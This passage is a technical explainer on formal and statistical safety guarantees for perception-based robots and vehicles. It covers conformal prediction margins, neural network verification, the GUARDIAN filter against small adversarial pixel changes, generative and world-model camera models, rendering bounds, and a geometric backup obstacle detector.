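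Engineers can calibrate rare conditions separately, as Suganda and Hu do for regions near the edge of the picture. Each condition with at least 19 runs gets its own finite 95% bound. But the robot then has to recognise which condition it is in, which is itself a perception task. Suganda and Hu's filter selects the region from the estimated state, which is least reliable near the edge of the picture. Engineers also cannot set aside calibration data for conditions they have not thought of.

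### Bounds that stop the robot

Wider bounds make a robot safer, but bounds that are too wide prevent it from doing its job. PwC enlarges obstacles by 0.73 metres, so the gap between two chairs must be more than 1.46 metres wide to leave any free space. Dixit and colleagues included passages about 1.8 metres wide in their hardware tests, which left the robot roughly 0.4 metres of free space.

A more accurate network narrows the bound, but the available data must be split between training and calibration. Dixit and colleagues divided 400 rooms between fine-tuning the detector and calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of new rooms. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76%. The enlargement grew because a smaller calibration set requires a score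 closer to the largest one.

In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to vary the margin along a planned path. Its inputs include passage width, obstacle density and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A conformal step then adds a fixed correction to every margin. They tested the method in simulated buildings where the laser scanner missed 18.8% of glass, other objects partly hid 57.5% of the obstacles, or the robot's position estimate drifted by about half a metre.

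The robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials with the learned margin and 87.8% with a fixed conformal margin. Compared with a planner without margins, its paths were 4.5% longer with the learned margin and 12.2% longer with the fixed margin. In a simulated shopping centre, the planner failed in 24.4% of trials without a margin and 9.6% with the learned margin. The learned margin kept the robot farther from obstacles at doorways and corners and let it pass closer to them in open space.

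The conformal guarantee does not imply these measured success rates. The calibration compares margins with true distances at single waypoints, but a path through one of the simulated offices has about 35 to 90 waypoints. An obstacle that the scanner misses also makes the passage look wider in the network's inputs, so the network may choose a smaller margin where the robot needs a larger one.

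## Computer verification of perception networks

Contract tests and conformal prediction measure a network's errors on sample images. Neural network verification instead computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for every input in a given set, including images nobody has recorded. The calculation uses the network's weights, which engineers know exactly, so within that set the guarantee has no sampling error or failure probability. But engineers have to define the set, which is the hard part for a camera.

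### Bounding a network's output

A tiny network shows how the calculation works. It reads the brightness x of a single pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and estimates the distance d̂ to a wall in metres. Its two neurons, a and b, output zero when their input is negative:

a = max(0, x + 2)

b = max(0, x)

d̂ = a − b

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Over all possible pixels, a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, so d̂ must lie between 0 and 3 metres. This range is correct but too wide, because the lower limit combines a = 1, which requires a black pixel, with b = 1, which requires a white one.

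A better method keeps every bound in terms of x. Since x + 2 is never negative here, a is simply x + 2. Neuron b has a kink at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

x ≤ b ≤ (x + 1)/2

Subtracting these lines from a gives

x/2 + 1.5 ≤ d̂ ≤ 2

The left side is smallest for a black pixel, where it equals 1. The estimate therefore lies between 1 and 2 metres, which is the exact range in this example.

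For a real network, the verifier works through the layers in the same way until it has a linear lower and upper bound on each output in terms of the pixels. Every kink leaves a gap between its two lines, and over many layers these gaps can make the final range far too wide, although never too narrow. Verifiers usually reduce this error by splitting the set of inputs and bounding each part separately. In the example, splitting at x = 0 removes the gap because b is exactly a straight line on either side. Splitting soon becomes impractical with many inputs, because halving the range of each of 128 pixels gives 2¹²⁸ parts.

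These bounds apply to the network's estimate, not the true distance. If the wall is 0.7 metres away, the tiny network overestimates the distance for every pixel value, and the calculation doesn't detect this error.

### Which images?

The taxiing network that several of these studies use takes an image of 8×16 pixels, or 128 brightness values between 0 and 1. A verifier can directly handle a precisely defined set of images, such as all those that differ from a given image by at most 0.02 in each pixel. But an image with a shadow that darkens a third of the runway by 0.3 is far outside this set, and most of the images in the set contain a faint speckle that no runway would produce.

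Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that a full proof would require a definition of all the images that look like a runway. Nobody can write such a definition pixel by pixel. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) wrote in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there was still no established mathematical model of the images a system might encounter in the real world.

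Researchers have therefore either limited the proof to small pixel changes or replaced the camera with a model that a verifier can analyse.

### GUARDIAN

GUARDIAN, the reachability filter by Rober and colleagues, runs a verifier while the machine is moving. It is designed to protect against an attacker who can change each pixel of the current image by at most ε. Every pixel of the unaltered image is therefore within ε of the same pixel in the received image, and the verifier bounds the network's estimate over all images that meet this condition. The resulting range, from x_low to x_high, contains the estimate the network would have produced without the attack.

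That estimate may itself be wrong, so the filter widens the range by e, a bound on the network's ordinary error on unaltered images:

X = [x_low − e, x_high + e]

Suppose the verifier calculates that the estimated distance to a wall would have been between 1.3 and 1.6 metres, and e is 0.2 metres. The wall is then between 1.1 and 1.8 metres away. GUARDIAN corrects commands as other reachability filters do, but takes the worst case over every state in X as well as over the disturbances.

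The verifier computes x_low and x_high from the weights, so they are mathematically certain, but the error e is an assumption. Rober and colleagues write that engineers can determine and verify e in a calibration stage after training. This means measuring it on a collection of images, so it has the same weakness as the other measured bounds. If the network is two metres off on a wet runway that the calibration data did not include, the true state can lie outside X even without an attack, and the theorem no longer applies. GUARDIAN's proof covers every small pixel change but relies on measurement for everything else the camera might record.

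The theorem also requires that, near the edge of the safe set, the same turning direction be at least as safe as the other for every state the machine might be in. At the left edge of a runway, turning right meets this condition. An obstacle in the middle of the runway would break it, because turning left would be safer from some possible positions and turning right from others, as with the robot near the chair leg. The software has to check during operation that X is small enough for the condition to hold, since an attack may widen X much more in some places than in others. The proof covers machines with a single control input, or ones that engineers can treat as several such machines.

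When these conditions hold, the machine can be safe even if no command is safe for every state in X. For example, suppose X extends past the left edge of the runway. A hard right turn cannot help an aircraft that is already off the runway, but the actual aircraft is still on it, and the turn is the best available command wherever on the runway the aircraft is.

In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 at 8×16 pixels, and ε was 0.021, about 2% of the range from black to white. An attack computed from the network's weights steered the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but with GUARDIAN it stayed on. Each step took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands. For about three metres of the journey, X extended past the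 edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn.

The team also simulated 100,000 trajectories from the possible starting states. None left the runway, but the simulation moved any state that fell outside X back into it. The results therefore test the steering calculation under the assumption that X contains the true state, and they provide no evidence about e.

Two smaller simulations show the benefit of computing a new range for every measurement, as GUARDIAN does. In one, a vehicle measured its distances to four landmarks and an attacker could change each measurement by 0.05. When most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, the attack caused larger position errors in some places. The computed ranges widened there, and the filter kept the vehicle farther from the boundary only where necessary. In the other, GUARDIAN and a measurement-robust CBF filter received the same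 ranges. The CBF filter was more cautious, and when ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its optimisation problem sometimes had no solution.

A limit ε on how much each pixel can change describes faint noise well, but not a sticker on the runway, which changes a few pixels completely. An ε large enough to include the sticker would also allow every other pixel to change just as much, and the verified range would be too wide to use.

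### An image generator in place of the camera

To produce a set of images that vary as views of a runway do, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. They connected the generator's output to the taxiing network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so a verifier can split the input ranges into small parts.

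The training data were 10,000 images of 8×16 pixels from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway in X-Plane 11. The team divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The team then used the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell counts as safe if no sequence of such steps from it leads off the runway.

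With the generator in place of the camera, the aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outwards, many of which probably could not turn in time anyway.

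Katz and colleagues introduced a recall measure to check how well the generator covers real images. For each training image, an optimiser finds the most similar image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Recall is the share of training images whose distance from this closest match is below a chosen limit. The distance is Euclidean over all the pixels, so changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1.

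This measure can rank generators, and it showed that one had left out large parts of the centreline. It is weaker evidence for the safety proof, because the team computed it on the generator's training images. It also doesn't show how small the distance must be to support the proof. In the GUARDIAN test, an attack that changed each of the 128 pixels by at most 0.021, a total distance of at most 0.24, steered an aircraft with the same perception network off the runway. Real images would rarely differ from generated ones in the most harmful way possible, but a small distance alone does not rule this out.

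The generator produced strange-looking images when the two extra numbers were near −1 or 1, so the team narrowed their range from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. Recall hardly changed, but the proof now covers fewer images. Nobody can say which runway conditions the narrower range excludes, because the numbers have no physical meaning.

The proof assumes that the controller updates the steering once a second. More frequent updates usually improve control, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain that existing methods can then prove safety only in a smaller region, because every step adds some over-approximation. Their method covers continuous steering. In each cell, it replaces the network with a linear formula plus an allowance for the difference. It uses the same image generator, so its results depend on the same model of the camera.

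### Noise from a real car

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) starts from a clean model of the sensor and adds a separate network for the noise. The team first applied this to the mountain car, with images of 20×30 pixels. The noise network can vary the contrast and blur, which have a physical meaning, unlike the generator's extra numbers. The team proved that the car reaches the top for every contrast and blur setting in the tested ranges. The proof required verifying more than 4,000 small intervals, which took an average of 13 to 17 hours each.

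The team compared the noise model with the simulator's own noisy images by running both through the network that estimates the car's position. The two estimates never differed by more than 5% of the track. This is more informative than a pixel distance because it measures the effect on the estimate that the controller uses.

Their second system was a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, and here the noise came from runs of a physical car. Metallic surfaces had reflected some of its laser beams away, so the scans showed gaps in the walls and the car crashed. Waite and colleagues trained a network on 115 recorded runs to predict which of 21 beams would be lost from a given position. They added another network to clean up the scans and proved that the car can take a right-hand turn safely if it starts within 10 centimetres of the middle of the corridor.

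The team had too little data to set any aside for testing. As a substitute, it simulated four controllers with the noise model, without the clean-up network, and compared the share of safe runs with the real car's record:

| Controller | Real car | Simulation with the noise model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 (used in the proof) | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% |

The noise model was realistic enough to distinguish the bad controller from the other three, but it was too optimistic for all four. The steering error it caused was small on average, but the largest errors covered the full steering range of 30 degrees. The noise model used in the proof predicted all 21 beams correctly in 87% of the training scans. A larger model did so in all of them, but the team wanted one small enough for its verifier. The team had not yet driven the verified system on a real track.

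### World models

A generator's extra numbers make verification harder because the verifier must account for every combination of them at every step. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove these numbers, using a world model that produces exactly one image for each state. They train it with penalties for wrong pixels and for images that make the controller act differently than the real image would. They tested it with 96×96 images on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving the mountain car uphill and swinging up a pendulum.

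They also use conformal prediction to connect the result to the original system. They run the system from random starting points, once with the original images and once with the generated ones, and record the largest difference between the two trajectories. They then widen the final set of reachable states by the conformal bound on this difference. If the widened set lies inside the goal region, the system succeeds with 95% probability.

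The table gives the bounds and the share of truly successful starting cells that the method could certify. Geng and colleagues judged true success by simulating 100 starting points in each cell.

| Task | 95% bound on the difference | Certified without widening | Certified with widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

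The pole has to stay within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of upright, and a difference of 0.093 radians is almost half that limit. Small errors also grow quickly in this task because a tilted pole keeps falling.

Like other conformal bounds, the 95% guarantee holds only on average, here over all starting points. The "real" images in this study came from simulation software, and the scenes did not vary. An outdoor camera records different images from the same position, which a model with one image per state cannot represent. Another version of the paper omits the conformal step and certifies only the system with generated images.

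*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces variation in an interpretable form. Its world model takes extra inputs for physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof over these ranges covers a definite set of conditions, at least as the model renders them.

In their main test, a car must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32×32 image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The team divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. It compared its verification procedure with an earlier one by Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak, using the earlier team's greyscale image generator. It then verified a colour version with its own world model.

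| Camera model and procedure | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator, earlier procedure | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey generator, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells have little to do with perception. With the braking power given in the paper, even a car with perfect vision could not stop in time from nearly a third of all states. Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the team had not yet analysed.

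The second row gives a complete result, but for a poor model of the camera. The grey generator scored 0.45 for structural similarity (1 means identical images) on images that were not in its training data. It reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. The colour world model scored 0.82, so its partial result is more informative about the system. In both cases the reference images came from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the world model to the camera it replaces.

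The team also had to change the perception network. The original colour version used attention, a mechanism that lets each part of an image influence how the network processes the others. Verifiers compute loose bounds on attention's output, so the team used a simpler convolutional network for the main result. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, the team verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. But the simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original, so engineers may have to give up accuracy to get a proof.

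### Bounding every view of a 3D scene

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a camera model made of Gaussian splats instead of a neural network. The splats are many soft-edged, coloured blobs fitted to photographs of a scene. To draw a pixel, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours, with nearer blobs hiding those behind them. The paper's program does this for a continuous range of camera positions and angles at once. It passes linear bounds through each drawing step, as a verifier does through the layers of a network, and outputs lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel.

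Sorting the blobs by distance caused particular difficulty because their order can change when the camera moves, and bounds that allow for every order can count the same blob several times. The team replaced sorting with a formula that checks, for each pair of blobs, whether one hides the other. They prove that the final bounds contain every image the drawing software could produce from the given range of views.

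The bounds are valid but often very wide. In the table below, the width is the average distance between the two colour limits of a pixel. A width of 1.73 would mean that a pixel could be anything from black to white. The sampled width comes from random camera positions within the same range, so it may slightly underestimate the true width.

| Scene | Camera shift, in scene units | Image size | Time | Computed width | Sampled width |
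|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 in any direction | 80×80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Airport | 0.5 in any direction | 160×160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Garden | 0.05 in one direction | 100×100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 0.002 in any direction | 200×200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

A perception network given the garden's bounds would have to allow for almost any picture. Splitting the range of views into smaller parts narrows the bounds but takes longer. In one scene, using 200 parts instead of 100 reduced the width of the bounds from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

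Li and colleagues checked that randomly drawn images fell within the bounds, which tests their program against the rendering software, not a camera. The garden and the stump are real places, but the proof does not cover how far the blobs differ from them. The experiments cover only the images, so they don't yet prove anything about a perception network or a moving robot. A proof built on the garden scene would apply only to that garden, with the objects and lighting in the reconstruction.

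### From the camera model to the camera

These methods still leave a gap between the proof and the real machine, but the gap is now in the camera model. If G(x) is the set of images the model can produce at state x, the proof covers the real machine only if every image its camera records at x is in G(x). This is the conformance condition of a perception contract, applied to the network's input instead of its output.

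The move helps because the verifier covers the network's response to every image in G(x), while a contract test covers only the samples. But conformance becomes harder to check. Checking a contract for the taxiing aircraft requires comparing two numbers, a position and a heading, while checking this condition requires comparing 128 pixels at the lowest resolution and 9,216 in the 96×96 images. For most of these systems, the comparison was with another simulator. The racing car's laser scans are the main exception, but the team had no data left for a test.

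Engineers could enlarge G(x) to make conformance more likely. If every real image is within a distance r of some generated image, a verifier can add all images within r of the generated ones to the set, much as GUARDIAN does with ε. Katz and colleagues suggest this combination as future work. Engineers would again have to measure r. Since a distance of 0.24 can already send the taxiing aircraft off the runway, r would have to be very small or the controller would need a filter.

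The conformal step by Geng and colleagues provides the most direct link, but it makes the computed proof only as certain as a calibrated bound. It also requires complete runs of the original system, and those runs alone would give an estimate of how often it fails. Verification adds a map of the starting states from which the system can fail.

Each model includes only the objects its designers chose to represent. In the braking example, the car always faces an obstacle and its network always reports a distance, so a proof for this car does not cover a network that fails to report an overturned lorry.

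### A simple detector beside the network

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues address missed obstacles by leaving the network unverified and adding a detector that people can analyse. The detector finds obstacles in laser scans using fixed geometric rules and no learned weights, so the team could work out the conditions under which it detects an obstacle. If it finds something in the vehicle's path that the network has not reported, the system intervenes to avoid a collision.

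Simple geometry shows what such an analysis can provide. Suppose a scanner's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, and the detector needs two beams on an upright surface to detect it. At d metres, neighbouring beams are about 0.007·d metres apart, so an object 30 centimetres tall is certain to be hit by two beams up to about 21 metres away. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 17 metres per second, ignoring its reaction time. The calculation gives a speed limit for a given size of obstacle, whatever the obstacle is, and needs no training images.

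This proof also assumes that the sensor's beams will hit an obstacle and reflect off it. A thin chain can hang between two beams, and glass and very dark materials may not reflect them. Engineers can test these assumptions one at a time, for example by measuring how much light a material returns at 20 metres, but they can't test every image a road could produce in that way.

The backup detector doesn't recognise pedestrians or predict where they are going, so it would not have corrected the predicted paths in the Tempe crash. It may also brake for steam or blowing leaves. If engineers suppress such false alarms with a delay, as Uber did, the stopping calculation has to include that delay. At 17 metres per second, a one-second delay adds 17 metres to the stopping distance. With that delay, the car could rely on the detector for the 30-centimetre object only below about 11 metres per second.
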